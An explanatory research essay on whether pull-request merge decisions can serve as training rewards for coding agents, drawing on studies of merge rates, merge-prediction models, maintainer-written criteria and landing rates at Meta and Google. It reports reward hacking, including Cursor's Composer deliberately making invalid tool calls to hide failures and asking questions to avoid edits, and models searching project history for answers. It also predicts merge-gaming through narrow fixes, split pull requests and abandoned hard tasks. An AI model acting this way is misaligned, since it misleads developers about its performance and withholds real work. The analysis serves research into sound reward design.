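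A developer can prevent an agent from learning to omit the disclosure by having the submission software add it to every pull request. The agent could still raise its merge rate in other ways, such as imitating trusted submitters or choosing lenient reviewers.

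## Do merge rewards favour small and easy changes?

An agent can also raise its merge rate by choosing what it changes. Merge records suggest that it would gain a lot by picking routine tasks and somewhat less by writing smaller changes. This would distort training more if the agent had more choice over its tasks and over how it divides its work into pull requests.

### Which tasks maintainers merge

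In the curated AIDev subset, which ends in July 2025, maintainers merged 84% of the agent pull requests that changed documentation, 79% of those that changed CI settings and 74% of those that changed build files. Ehsani and colleagues report lower rates for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%). They count open pull requests as not merged, so slower decisions on performance work could explain part of the gap.

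Codex dominates averages over AIDev, which was enough to reverse a result in the study by Yu and colleagues. Separate rates for each agent are a way to check for the same problem here:

| Agent | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 92% | 81% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 43% | 35% |
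| GitHub Copilot | 61% | 38% | 42% | 27% |

Every agent had a higher merge rate for documentation than for performance work. The gap was 24 to 36 percentage points for all agents except Claude Code, which submitted only three performance changes.

The difference between features and bug fixes, however, comes from the mix of agents. Overall, maintainers merged about 71% of features and 64% of fixes, but Devin was the only agent with a higher merge rate for features than for fixes. Codex wrote 69% of the features and 54% of the fixes. If the fixes had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the features, maintainers would have merged about 71% of them too.

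Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used finer categories. They took 9,428 agent pull requests submitted to Python projects up to November 2025 and used a statistical model to sort them by description into 24 types of task. When they checked 100 by hand, 87% were in the right category. Documentation, dependency updates and tests were the most common types.

Merge rates were mostly above 80% for CI settings, dependencies, typos and documentation, and between 60% and 80% for new functions and user interfaces. The lowest rates, at times below 60%, were for changes that connected a program to a language model, evaluated a model or edited JSON templates.

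These differences may be shrinking. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal parts. By the last part, merge rates for many task types had converged to 60–75%. Rates for tests, dependencies and documentation had fallen, while those for new functions had risen.

Maintainers may have started checking routine work more closely, or agents may have become better at harder work. A shift in the mix of agents could also have produced the convergence, since Codex supplied 64% of the data. Whatever the cause, the mid-2025 gap of 29 points between documentation and performance work may not apply to current labels.

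### How much smaller are merged changes?

Merged changes in the AIDev subset tend to be slightly smaller than unmerged ones. Ehsani and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every merged pull request with every unmerged one. Delta is the share of pairs in which the merged change is larger, minus the share in which it is smaller. For changed lines, delta was −0.17, which means that, ignoring ties, the unmerged change was larger in about 58.5% of pairs, compared with 50% if size made no difference. For changed files, delta was −0.10, or 55% of pairs.

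The paper's regression coefficient implies that 1,000 additional lines lower the odds of a merge by only 0.3%. The paper's text instead gives a drop of about 1% for each additional line, which would leave a 500-line change with less than 1% of the odds of a one-line change. Even the regression figure is a poor guide to ordinary changes, because a few enormous pull requests can dominate this kind of estimate.

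The mix of agents doesn't explain why larger changes are merged less often. In *The Dose Makes the Agent* (2026), Destefanis, de Souza Santos and colleagues used dose-response analysis, a method from medicine for studying how an outcome varies with dose, and treated the size of the change as the dose. They found a negative relationship between size and the chance of a merge for every agent, as Farrag (2026) reports in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. Nachuma and Zibran also found that larger changes were less likely to be merged, after adjusting for the agent and for reviewers' engagement.

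Agents that make large changes can still have a high merge rate. In the Python data, Claude Code's merged changes were larger than merged human changes from the same repositories, and much larger than Copilot's. After adjusting for the repository, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that Claude Code had the highest merge probability of the five agents, at 84%, compared with 60% for Copilot. The estimate for Claude Code is based on only about 200 pull requests.

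Measuring size in commits instead of lines can reverse the relationship. Yoshioka and colleagues found that one more commit multiplied the odds of a merge by 2.11 for Copilot and 1.57 for Codex, but lowered them by about 7% for Devin. Contributors often add commits in response to a review, so the increases for Copilot and Codex probably don't mean that maintainers like larger changes from those agents.

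### Does size itself lead to rejection?

Large changes often come from hard tasks, so they might be merged less often even if maintainers ignored size. Ehsani and colleagues compared changes without holding the task constant. Nachuma and Zibran adjusted for the agent and for reviewers' engagement, but that doesn't remove differences in difficulty either.

A large change is also more likely to contain a mistake, even if its author is just as careful with each part. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of editing each file correctly, and its mistakes are independent. A change to five files is entirely correct 90% of the time, but a change to fifty files only 36% of the time. If maintainers merge fewer large changes for this reason, the label is accurate.

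Maintainers sometimes object specifically to a pull request's size. Ehsani and colleagues quote one who wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Nakashima and colleagues rarely found such complaints in the closed pull requests they read.

Size may matter more among the many pull requests closed without an explanation. Many reviewers told Afroz and colleagues that they were likely to close a pull request unread if it changed too many files. If they do, adjusting for reviewers' engagement hides part of the effect of size, because the statistical model attributes these closures to a lack of engagement rather than to size.

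Some maintainers want the opposite, as in the earlier case where a larger pull request absorbed an agent's smaller one.

Researchers could separate size from difficulty by writing a short and a longer solution to the same task, checking that both work equally well, and choosing at random which one to submit. Any difference in merge rates would then come from the length of the solution.

### Do small changes deserve more reward?

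A change larger than its task requires is worse because maintainers have to read and maintain the extra code. Agents seem prone to writing extra code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that commits made with an agent's help tended to add more lines, in more files, than human commits. A quarter of the agent-assisted commits added at least 114 lines, and commits that added only one to five lines were 36% less common among them than among human commits.

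Some of the extra code is unwanted. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, read 500 commits that undid agents' work. The most common reasons were unintended side effects and overengineering (22.3%), just ahead of code that didn't work correctly (22.1%). A reward that favours smaller changes would therefore correct a real fault, up to a point.

Small changes are probably easier to check, and this alone can give them a higher merge rate than the large changes that some tasks need. Farrag cites research at Microsoft by Bosu and colleagues, which found that the share of useful review comments fell as changes touched more files.

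The following invented numbers show the effect on the label. Small and large changes are equally good, but reviewers judge the small ones more accurately:

| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is good | 70% | 70% |
| Good changes merged | 95% | 75% |
| Bad changes merged | 10% | 25% |
| All changes merged | 70% | 60% |
| Merged changes that are good | 96% | 88% |

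The label is more reliable for small changes, so a developer has reason to trust it more for those changes. But that doesn't justify rewarding the agent more for writing them, since in this example they are no better than the large ones.

A short change can still be hard to check, because the reviewer may need to know a lot about the rest of the program. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026 and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the detection software misses many of these references. The odds that a comment named such code were 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files.

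Engineers at the software company Rootly care less about the size of a change than about its "blast radius", or how much damage it could do (InfoQ, 2026). They put every significant feature behind a feature flag, a switch that is off when the code is merged, and then turn the feature on for their own team, a few customers, 10% of customers and finally everyone. A team that works this way can merge a large change at little risk, so its labels may be less biased against large changes. But its merges are also weaker evidence of whether a feature works, because most of the checking happens afterwards.

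### Several attempts at the same task

If a scoring model estimates the chance of a merge for several attempts at the same task, subtracting the average estimate from each one removes the advantage of an easy task or a lenient project. But the agent can still earn a higher reward by doing less of the task.

Suppose a spreadsheet tool crashes on empty files and, for the same reason, on files with only a heading row. The bug report mentions only the empty files. A narrow fix handles those and has an 85% chance of being merged. A thorough fix handles both cases but changes more code, and has a 70% chance. If half the attempts are of each kind, the average chance is 77.5%, so the narrow fix's expected reward is 0.075 above average and the thorough fix's is 0.075 below.

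Now suppose the task is harder and both chances are 40 points lower. The average also drops by 40 points, so the narrow fix is still 0.075 above it. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the task's difficulty but not the advantage of the narrow fix.

That advantage is harmless if nobody opens a file with only a heading row. If people do, they will report the remaining crash, and an agent rewarded for merges could earn a second reward for fixing what it left out the first time.

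### When the agent can choose its tasks

An agent that chooses its own tasks has a stronger incentive to avoid hard ones. At the mid-2025 merge rates, a documentation pull request earns an average reward of 0.84, while a performance improvement earns 0.55. The documentation probably takes less work as well. If the agent can write six documentation changes in the time it needs for one performance improvement, it earns about 5.0 instead of 0.55, or roughly nine times as much, unless the developer gives valuable tasks more weight.

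A developer usually assigns the task, but the agent may still have some choice. If asked to make a program load large files faster, it could rewrite the file reader or add a note to the documentation that recommends splitting large files. It could also give up on a difficult task before opening a pull request.

Whether an agent can raise its average reward by abandoning hard tasks depends on how the developer scores abandoned tasks. Suppose an agent gets equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and its changes have a 90% chance of being merged on easy tasks and a 30% chance on hard ones. If it submits everything, its average reward is 0.6. If it abandons the hard tasks and the developer leaves them out of the data, its average rises to 0.9, although it gets less done. If the developer counts each abandoned task as 0, its average is 0.45, which is lower than if it had submitted everything.

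Developers also shape the labels by choosing which tasks to give agents. In the Python projects, they most often assigned documentation, dependency updates and tests. Merge records therefore contain many examples of successful routine work and relatively few of the hard tasks where a better agent would be most useful.

Live merges somewhat limit this behavior. If an agent sent Jonas twenty small documentation changes a week, he would soon start closing them, and the reward for writing more would fall. A scoring model trained on decisions he made when he received fewer of these changes wouldn't reflect his impatience.

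### When the agent can split its work

Some agents can open several pull requests for one task, so a reward of 1 for every merge can favour splitting the work. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of being merged as one large pull request, but if it is split into four parts, each part has an 80% chance. The expected reward is 0.5 for the single pull request and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the four parts, which is more than six times as much.

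If each part is useful by itself, splitting the pull request into four raises the average share of the work that gets merged from 50% to 80%, which is much less than the sixfold increase in expected reward. If the parts work only together, splitting makes the project more likely to end up with an incomplete feature. Assuming the four decisions are independent, the chance that maintainers merge all four parts is 0.8⁴, or 41%, compared with 50% for the single pull request.

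Most of the extra reward comes from counting each pull request separately rather than from better work. If the four parts shared a single reward, splitting would raise the average only from 0.5 to 0.8. A full reward for each part gives the agent a reason to keep splitting, since twenty tiny parts, each with a 95% chance of being merged, would earn 19 on average.

Splitting a pull request can still help reviewers, who can understand a small part more easily and reject a flawed part without losing the rest. The maintainer who found a pull request too long to review asked for smaller ones, and Yoshioka and colleagues recommend dividing agents' work into smaller tasks.

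But each part needs its own description, CI run and review, and reviewers have to work out how the parts fit together. They may also merge the first few parts before realizing they don't want the feature. A merge reward gives the agent no reason to stop splitting when further splitting does more harm than good, as long as the additional parts still get merged.

### What Cursor's model learned from users

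Training on live feedback has already taught one coding model, Cursor's Composer, to avoid risky work. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor turns users' reactions to the model into rewards and uses them to update it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. This improved Composer 1.5 in some ways. Its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

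Composer, Cursor's model, also found two ways to avoid penalties. One was to deliberately make invalid tool calls, which are the fixed-format requests it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. The abandoned tasks in the earlier example create the same incentive if the developer leaves them out of the data.

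The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave the model an incentive to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward. They say the editing rate would otherwise have dropped sharply.

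These rewards came from how people used Cursor's editor, not from merges, so the case is only an analogy. But it shows that a model can learn to avoid difficult work when the reward makes avoiding it safer than trying it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with live feedback than in simulated tasks, because real users want to get something done and don't tolerate cheating. This may be less true of merge rewards. A user who asks for an edit will notice if the agent responds with another question, but a maintainer who receives a correct, trivial fix has little reason to complain and may never learn that the agent skipped a harder problem.

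None of the studies of merge rates described here trained an agent, so the shift towards small and easy changes is only a prediction. The OpenHands critic doesn't test the prediction either, because it is a scoring model and not an agent rewarded for its own merges. A developer could test it by giving an agent the same set of easy and hard tasks before and after training on merges. If the prediction is right, the trained agent would write narrower fixes, split its work more often or abandon more of the hard tasks.

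## Can a model that predicts merges serve as a reward?

A merge-prediction model estimates the probability that maintainers will merge a pull request. As a reward, it would score a change in seconds instead of waiting for maintainers to decide. But the model also learns the errors in its merge labels, and much of the accuracy researchers report comes from information that is useless or harmful in a reward.

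### Two ways to train the model

The usual method takes one pull request at a time. The model reads the change and outputs a probability p, and the training software compares p with the merge label m using the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)]

If Jonas merged Mira's fix (m = 1), an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. If maintainers merge 70% of the changes in a group that the model cannot distinguish, an output of 0.7 for each change minimizes the average loss for that group.

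A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces the maintainers' biases. In the earlier invented example, maintainers merged half of the bad small changes and half of the good large ones, so such a model would give both a score of 0.5.

The other method uses pairs. The model gives a score s₁ to a merged attempt at an issue and s₀ to an unmerged attempt at the same issue, and the loss depends only on the difference:

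L = −log σ(s₁ − s₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.20 when the merged pull request scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 0.5, and 1.70 when the scores are swapped. Adding 3 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so learning that an issue is easy or a project is lenient doesn't help the model reduce it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, trained a model to score bug fixes, using a pairwise loss combined with a loss on each individual score. They sampled four fixes for each bug and labelled them by running the project's tests, so they could easily find a better and a worse attempt. Pairs are harder to get from merge decisions, because maintainers don't judge four rival fixes on demand. A developer has to find issues that happened to attract several pull requests, and in many of those pairs, one attempt went unmerged because it arrived second.

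### Why reported accuracy misleads

The 2014 model by Gousios and colleagues was right 86% of the time, barely more often than a model that always predicts a merge. An agent would learn nothing if that constant prediction were its reward, because every attempt would get the same score.

AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a model scores a random merged pull request above a random unmerged one, and a constant prediction gets 0.5 however common merges are. But AUC can still be high for a model that doesn't use the code at all. Suppose one project merges 95% of its pull requests, another merges 30%, and both receive the same number. A model that outputs 0.95 for everything in the first project and 0.30 for everything in the second has an AUC of about 0.85 overall, but only 0.5 within each project, which is no better than guessing.

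Leakage, where a model uses information that wouldn't be available when making a real prediction, also inflates results. Islam, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews*, point out that the 2014 study calculated its features when a pull request was merged or closed, so the features included comments made during the review. Leakage may not explain much of that model's AUC, though. Three features were enough to reach 0.94, and only one of them, the number of changed files, could grow during review.

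The npm model by Dey and Mockus still had an AUC of 0.89 without the features that change after submission. In a more realistic test, they trained the model on pre-2017 pull requests to Bootstrap, a toolkit for building websites, and predicted the outcomes of later ones. The AUC was 0.94 with all the features but only 0.77 without the ones that change after submission.

A likely reason for this drop is that Bootstrap is a single project, so a model can't use differences between projects and has to rely on the change and its author. The passage of time can't account for the drop, since the full model did as well on later pull requests as it had elsewhere.

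### Predicting from what is known at submission

Islam and colleagues built PredCR, a model that predicts whether a code change will be merged, using only information available when the contributor submits it. They trained and tested it on 146,612 changes to Eclipse, LibreOffice and GerritHub. Contributors or reviewers had abandoned about 12% of these changes. PredCR combines many small decision trees and uses 25 features of the reviewers, the author, the project, the description and the code. Its average AUC was about 0.85.

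They also trained a separate model on each group of features:

| Features used | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.77 |
| Author | 0.67 |
| Project | 0.58 |
| Code | 0.57 |
| Text of the description | 0.53 |
| All five groups | 0.85 |

PredCR's code features barely beat guessing. They work for any programming language, so they can't capture whether the code is correct, and a model given the text of the change might do better. But most of PredCR's success comes from information about who wrote the change and who will review it.

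That is fine for PredCR's purpose, which is to help reviewers decide what to read first. But even there, a change with a low score waits longer, and its author may abandon it for that reason. The low score would then have helped cause the outcome it predicted, and any model later trained on that outcome would learn partly from the score's effect.

### MathlibPR

*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether large language models, which can read the code itself, can recognize code that is ready to merge. It uses pull requests to Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in the language Lean. A computer checks every proof in Lean, so Mathlib's reviewers mostly judge other things, such as whether a theorem is general enough, follows the naming rules and fits the rest of the library. They had a backlog of roughly 300 pull requests, with a median wait of about two weeks.

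Xie and colleagues started with 33,444 pull requests closed as of April 2026 and kept those that changed Lean files and had usable records. From these they took snapshots of the code, each from one point in a pull request's history. Every snapshot had passed Mathlib's build checks, so a model couldn't succeed by spotting code that didn't compile.

A "merge-ready" snapshot was the version of a pull request that Mathlib accepted. A "not merge-ready" snapshot was either the first version that passed the checks, if the contributor later revised it, or the last version of a pull request that was never merged. The final set had 11,409 merge-ready snapshots and 4,486 that were not merge-ready. Only 799 of the latter came from pull requests that were never merged, so "not merge-ready" usually meant that the code changed before it was merged.

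Xie and colleagues tested four open models on the full set and two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 snapshots of each kind. The agents could search a copy of the library but not its history or the web. Each system had to answer "ready", "not ready" or "uncertain" and give a score between 0 and 1.

The systems received information in three stages. At first they saw the change, the affected files and a digest of Mathlib's guidelines. The second stage added automatic diagnostics on matters such as style, imports and documentation, and the third added the pull request's title and description. These are the results with all the information:

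| System | AUC | Ready snapshots recognized | Not-ready snapshots recognized | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.52 | 69.8% | 2.3% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 48.3% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 0.53 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 0.52 | 0.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Codex | 0.61 | 92.0% | 12.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Code | 0.66 | 38.0% | 12.0% | 56.2% |

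"Uncertain" and unusable answers count as errors here. The theorem-proving models Goedel and Kimina mostly replied with prose or Lean code instead of the required format. Many of Claude Code's failures were timeouts, so its low recognition rates partly reflect the time limit.

Codex recognized most of the ready code because it called nearly everything ready. The totals imply that it also accepted about 83% of the snapshots that weren't ready. If a developer gave a reward of 1 for each "ready" verdict, the average reward would be 0.92 for ready code and 0.83 for the rest. The slope, which was 1 − α − β for maintainers' decisions, would be the difference between these averages, 0.09. For DeepSeek it would be about 0.03.

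More context mainly made some models more likely to approve. DeepSeek recognized 33% of the ready snapshots at the first stage and 70% at the third, but the share of the others it recognized fell from 3.5% to 2.3%. The AUC of both agents dropped slightly. The diagnostics could reveal possible problems, but the systems still had to predict which ones a reviewer would insist on fixing, and the title and description helped little with that.

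Xie and colleagues also tested the models on 3,687 pairs, each with an early version and the accepted version of the same pull request. DeepSeek scored the accepted version higher 51% of the time and Qwen 49%, counting ties as half. The models therefore couldn't detect improvement even when the author, the topic and the goal were the same.

These results are weak evidence about what a purpose-built reward model could do. Nobody trained these systems on merge labels, four of them are fairly small, and newer models have replaced the two that ran the agents. The labels may also keep even the best possible score low. Some revisions were probably minor, and no Mathlib expert has tried the task under the same conditions, so we don't know how high a score is achievable.

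Xie and colleagues suggest training reward models on the pairs of early and accepted versions. This risks leakage, because the accepted versions come from Mathlib's main branch and the early ones from contributors' branches. Some of the diagnostics for accepted code also had to be generated afterwards. A model could learn to tell the versions apart by these differences instead of by the quality of the mathematics.

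### A good forecast can be a bad reward

A merge forecast has to be accurate for pull requests that people would submit with or without it. A reward influences what an agent submits, so it should depend only on things that make a pull request better. The author, project and size of a pull request all improve a forecast, but each causes a different problem in a reward.

When training compares several attempts at one task, most of the effect of author and project on the score cancels out, so the reward depends on the rest of the model, which predicts merges less well. A model like PredCR could have an overall AUC of 0.85 and still be close to guessing when it compares two attempts by the same agent. When training compares different tasks, author and project affect the reward again. Small changes have an advantage in both cases.

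One remedy is to show the model only the patch. BoostAPR's scoring model sees the changed lines but not the bug report, so that it can't favor fixes for easy bugs. Li and colleagues used it to train an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the full training process, the agent solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, about 23 points more than before. They attribute most of the gain in the reinforcement learning stage to the scoring model, so a patch evidently contains useful information about whether it will pass tests.

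A model that sees only the patch has less information about whether a project wants the change. Mira's three lines suit Jonas's project but not the accounting tool, and a model that sees only those lines has to give them the same score in both cases. The model may also recognize a well-known project from file names in the patch, and then the project's leniency can still affect the score.

Another remedy is to hide who submitted the change. Deleting the account name isn't enough if other features reveal the submitter. Suppose core members write one-line descriptions and newcomers write long ones, and maintainers merge more of the core members' work. A model without access to names could learn to score long descriptions lower, and an agent trained on those scores would then stop explaining its changes.

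A developer may do better to include the author's role during training and then set it to the same value for every attempt when scoring. The model can then attribute the core members' advantage to their role instead of their descriptions. Yu and colleagues saw a similar correction when adding features reversed the sign of their model's weight on the co-author line. But this method only works for influences that the developer has measured, and only if some core members write long descriptions and some newcomers write short ones.

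Training on pairs from the same issue removes differences between projects and tasks without measuring them. It doesn't remove a preference for small changes or for whoever submitted first. Pairs from the same pull request avoid the second problem, but the accepted version always comes later, so a model could learn to reward signs of revision, such as extra comments, whether or not they improve the code.

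A useful test of a reward model would therefore have it rank several attempts at each task and compare that ranking with independent judgments of the code. A high AUC across thousands of unrelated pull requests can't replace this test.

### What happens when an agent trains against the model

A model that passes such a test can still fail later, because training changes the attempts it has to score. In an invented example, one in 1,000 of an agent's attempts contains bad code and a confident comment saying that the code handles all edge cases. The model gives these attempts 0.99 because similar comments appeared in merged changes, while it gives ordinary good attempts 0.8.

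In a test on 1,000 random attempts, this error would barely affect the AUC. But if the developer generates 1,000 attempts at a task and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the comment, in which case the developer will keep one that does. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many steps, because attempts with the comment score above average and the agent becomes more likely to write it again.

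This can happen without the agent understanding the scoring model. Egashira and colleagues saw the same process with simpler rewards, when models learned to use a word that the scorer wrongly accepted.

Test-based rewards have a similar problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard tasks, nearly every frontier model tested tried to find the existing solution, for example by searching the project's history, even where the answer wasn't available. A developer can block access to the solution, but it's harder to list everything a learned model might overrate.

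Developers can limit the damage by penalizing an agent for moving too far from its original behavior. Li and colleagues did this by comparing their agent's outputs with those of a frozen copy. The penalty slows the spread of bad behavior, but it also limits how much the agent can improve.

Developers can also repair the scorer during training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes using earlier versions of SWE-2, a coding model, to repeatedly make the programs that check its work harder to fool. Tests are easier to repair than a merge-prediction model because an engineer can add a missing case. Maintainers have never seen the agent's new tricks, so old merge labels include no rejections of them.

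### Criteria written by maintainers

A developer can ask maintainers what a particular change must do, rather than infer their preferences from old decisions. FrontierCode works this way. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a second version in which more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, working on projects they maintain.

As in the first version, a solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, a criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason not to merge. Lu and colleagues explain the kinds of check in the first version, which the second largely keeps:

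- Hidden tests check what the code does, and a language model can adapt them if a valid solution uses different names.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch unrelated edits.
- A language model judges readability and design against written instructions.

None of these checks depends on who submitted the change or how busy the maintainers are. The new version has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the same bug exists in two places and the task mentions only one, the agent should fix both. The added weight on thoroughness counters the advantage that a merge reward gives to narrow fixes.

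Writing the criteria also exposed flaws in merged code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle edge cases. An automated audit found a security vulnerability in one of the merged versions.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition's own SWE-2 came third of eight models on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, falling from 50.0% to 23.9%. The harder tasks are enough to explain this fall, since Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained SWE-2 from, fell by just as much. The fall therefore doesn't show that SWE-2 was fitted too closely to the old criteria.

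The evidence that FrontierCode's verdicts match maintainers' decisions is mostly indirect. For the first version, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then wrote a valid but unusual one to check that it wasn't rejected. The author also wrote four solutions meant to cover the range of scores. Other developers and Cognition's researchers reviewed the result, and researchers solved some tasks themselves.

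Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, another set of coding tasks. They describe this in one place as fewer false acceptances and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. The comparison is also lenient, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Lu and colleagues don't report how often maintainers would agree with the verdicts if they reviewed the same patches without seeing the scores. METR ran this kind of blind review for SWE-bench, and it would be the most direct check here too.

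*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a similar benchmark with 100 tasks from 87 projects. Nearly half of the tasks come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. These patches make the grader's reliability easier to test, but only against mistakes that somebody anticipated. An agent in training may find others, especially in criteria that a language model judges.

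The labor required is the main obstacle to using such criteria as a training reward. At 40 hours per task, 1,000 tasks would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Blockers also give little guidance on hard tasks, because if all of an agent's attempts fail one, they all score zero and training has no difference in scores to learn from. A merge-prediction model gives every attempt its own score and needs no new work from maintainers, but the score doesn't show which of the maintainers' requirements an attempt failed to meet.

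## What do landing rates at Meta and Google measure?

Maintainers cannot write criteria fast enough for large-scale training, but Meta and Google already pay thousands of engineers to review code, and both have published how often those engineers accept AI-written changes. At Meta, a change "lands" when it enters the shared code base (Adams, Banga and colleagues, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). Google calls this "submitting", but this section uses "landing" for both. The published rates range from under 10% to over 90%, largely because they measure different things.

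### Review among colleagues

Google develops its software in one repository with billions of lines of code, according to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). Most of Meta's code is also in a single repository. Engineers within each company use the same review tool and the same kinds of automatic checks. Their work is usually assigned. For example, when a test fails in landed code at Meta, a bot opens a task for the engineer responsible. Reviewers therefore seldom have to wonder, as Jonas does, who submitted a change or whether anybody wants it.

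Reviews at Meta are quick, with a median time of 2.5 hours and about 75% finished within a day, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025). But paid reviewers also run short of time. Adams and colleagues report that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and that changes landed by people roughly doubled in length. The share reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of reviews pending.

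### What has to happen before a change lands

A landing rate combines all the steps between the event its denominator counts and the event its numerator counts. For a change to land, an agent has to produce it. Automatic checks then build and test it, and sometimes a second model judges it. A reviewer has to open and approve it, and a last round of checks has to pass.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 attempts to fix bugs. Of these, 400 pass the tests, a quality filter selects 200 of those to show to engineers, and 120 land. The landing rate is 60% for the changes engineers see, 30% for all the changes that passed the tests, and 12% for all attempts, which is how often the agent succeeds.

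Suppose nobody opened 40 of the 80 changes that were shown but didn't land, reviewers rejected 32, and 8 failed the final checks. If a developer labels every attempt that didn't land as 0, only 32 of the 880 zeros reflect a reviewer's rejection.

The company can also raise the 60% landing rate without improving the agent, by filtering more strictly. If the filter showed engineers only the 100 most promising of 1,000 attempts and 80 landed, the landing rate would be 80% of the changes shown but only 8% of all attempts.

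### Tests written for Meta's apps

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that wrote extra tests for Instagram and Facebook in late 2023. It submitted a test only if the test built, passed five times in a row and ran code that the existing tests missed. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests it submitted, according to the paper's summary.

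That figure matches 196 accepted tests out of 267, which excludes 61 tests nobody reviewed and 11 the team withdrew. Engineers accepted 58% of all 339 submitted tests. The tool improved 10% of the test classes (groups of related tests) it worked on. Only 4% of its roughly 32,500 attempts to write a test passed the filters, and engineers accepted about 0.6% of all attempts.

The reviewers caught problems that the filters had missed. They rejected one test that ran a half-written function without checking the result, which increased coverage but could hardly detect a bug. They also rejected a test of a trivial function.

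A later tool, ACH, plants a bug in a copy of the code and writes a test that catches it. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to guard against privacy faults. In December 2024, engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 140 of the 191 tests they reviewed, again 73%, but considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy. They accepted many of the others for covering untested code or an unusual case. A reward for landing would give those tests full credit, even though they didn't serve their intended purpose.

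The two teams also had different standards, even though they had the same employer. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests and WhatsApp's accepted 50 of 91, although WhatsApp's engineers rated the tests at least as relevant to privacy as Messenger's did. The researchers had screened half of the Messenger tests by hand, but engineers still accepted 43 of the 50 unscreened ones. Foster and colleagues suggest that team culture may explain the gap. With only six reviewers on each team, a few strict individuals could also account for it.

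### Fixes for failing tests

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports on Meta's Engineering Agent, which tries to repair code when a test fails. From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 and landed 405, which is 31.5% of the reviewed fixes and 25.5% of all published ones. Engineers could modify a fix before landing it, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

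Before a fix reached an engineer, the failing test had to pass, an AI judge had to approve the code, and CI had to succeed. To test the judge, engineers labeled 244 of the agent's patches and found only 57 acceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones. Of the 161 patches it let through, 46 (29%) were acceptable, compared with 23% before filtering.

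The 29% is close to the 31.5% of reviewed fixes that landed, which suggests that many of the fixes that didn't land weren't good enough. But the labeled patches may have differed from the ones in production, and the percentages could be similar even if engineers landed some of the wrong fixes.

Engineers gave other reasons in their comments. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed unpredictably, and 19 described partly correct solutions that were still useful. In another 11, engineers pointed out that the agent didn't understand the production system, and 6 came from people who couldn't find a suitable reviewer. The sample wasn't random, so these shares are only a rough guide.

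Some engineers used a partial solution as the starting point for their own fix. If they landed their version separately, the agent's change would count as a failure even though it had saved them time.

Meta responded by checking for existing fixes before publishing and by giving engineers incentives to review more AI-written code. Both could raise the landing rate without making the agent better at fixing code.

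### Fixes for review comments

MetaMateCR, the tool that Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues describe, writes a patch in response to a reviewer's comment. It shows the patch to the change's author if the patch passes the build, linters and tests, or if the reviewer approves it. The author can then apply the patch to the larger change, which still needs approval before it can land.

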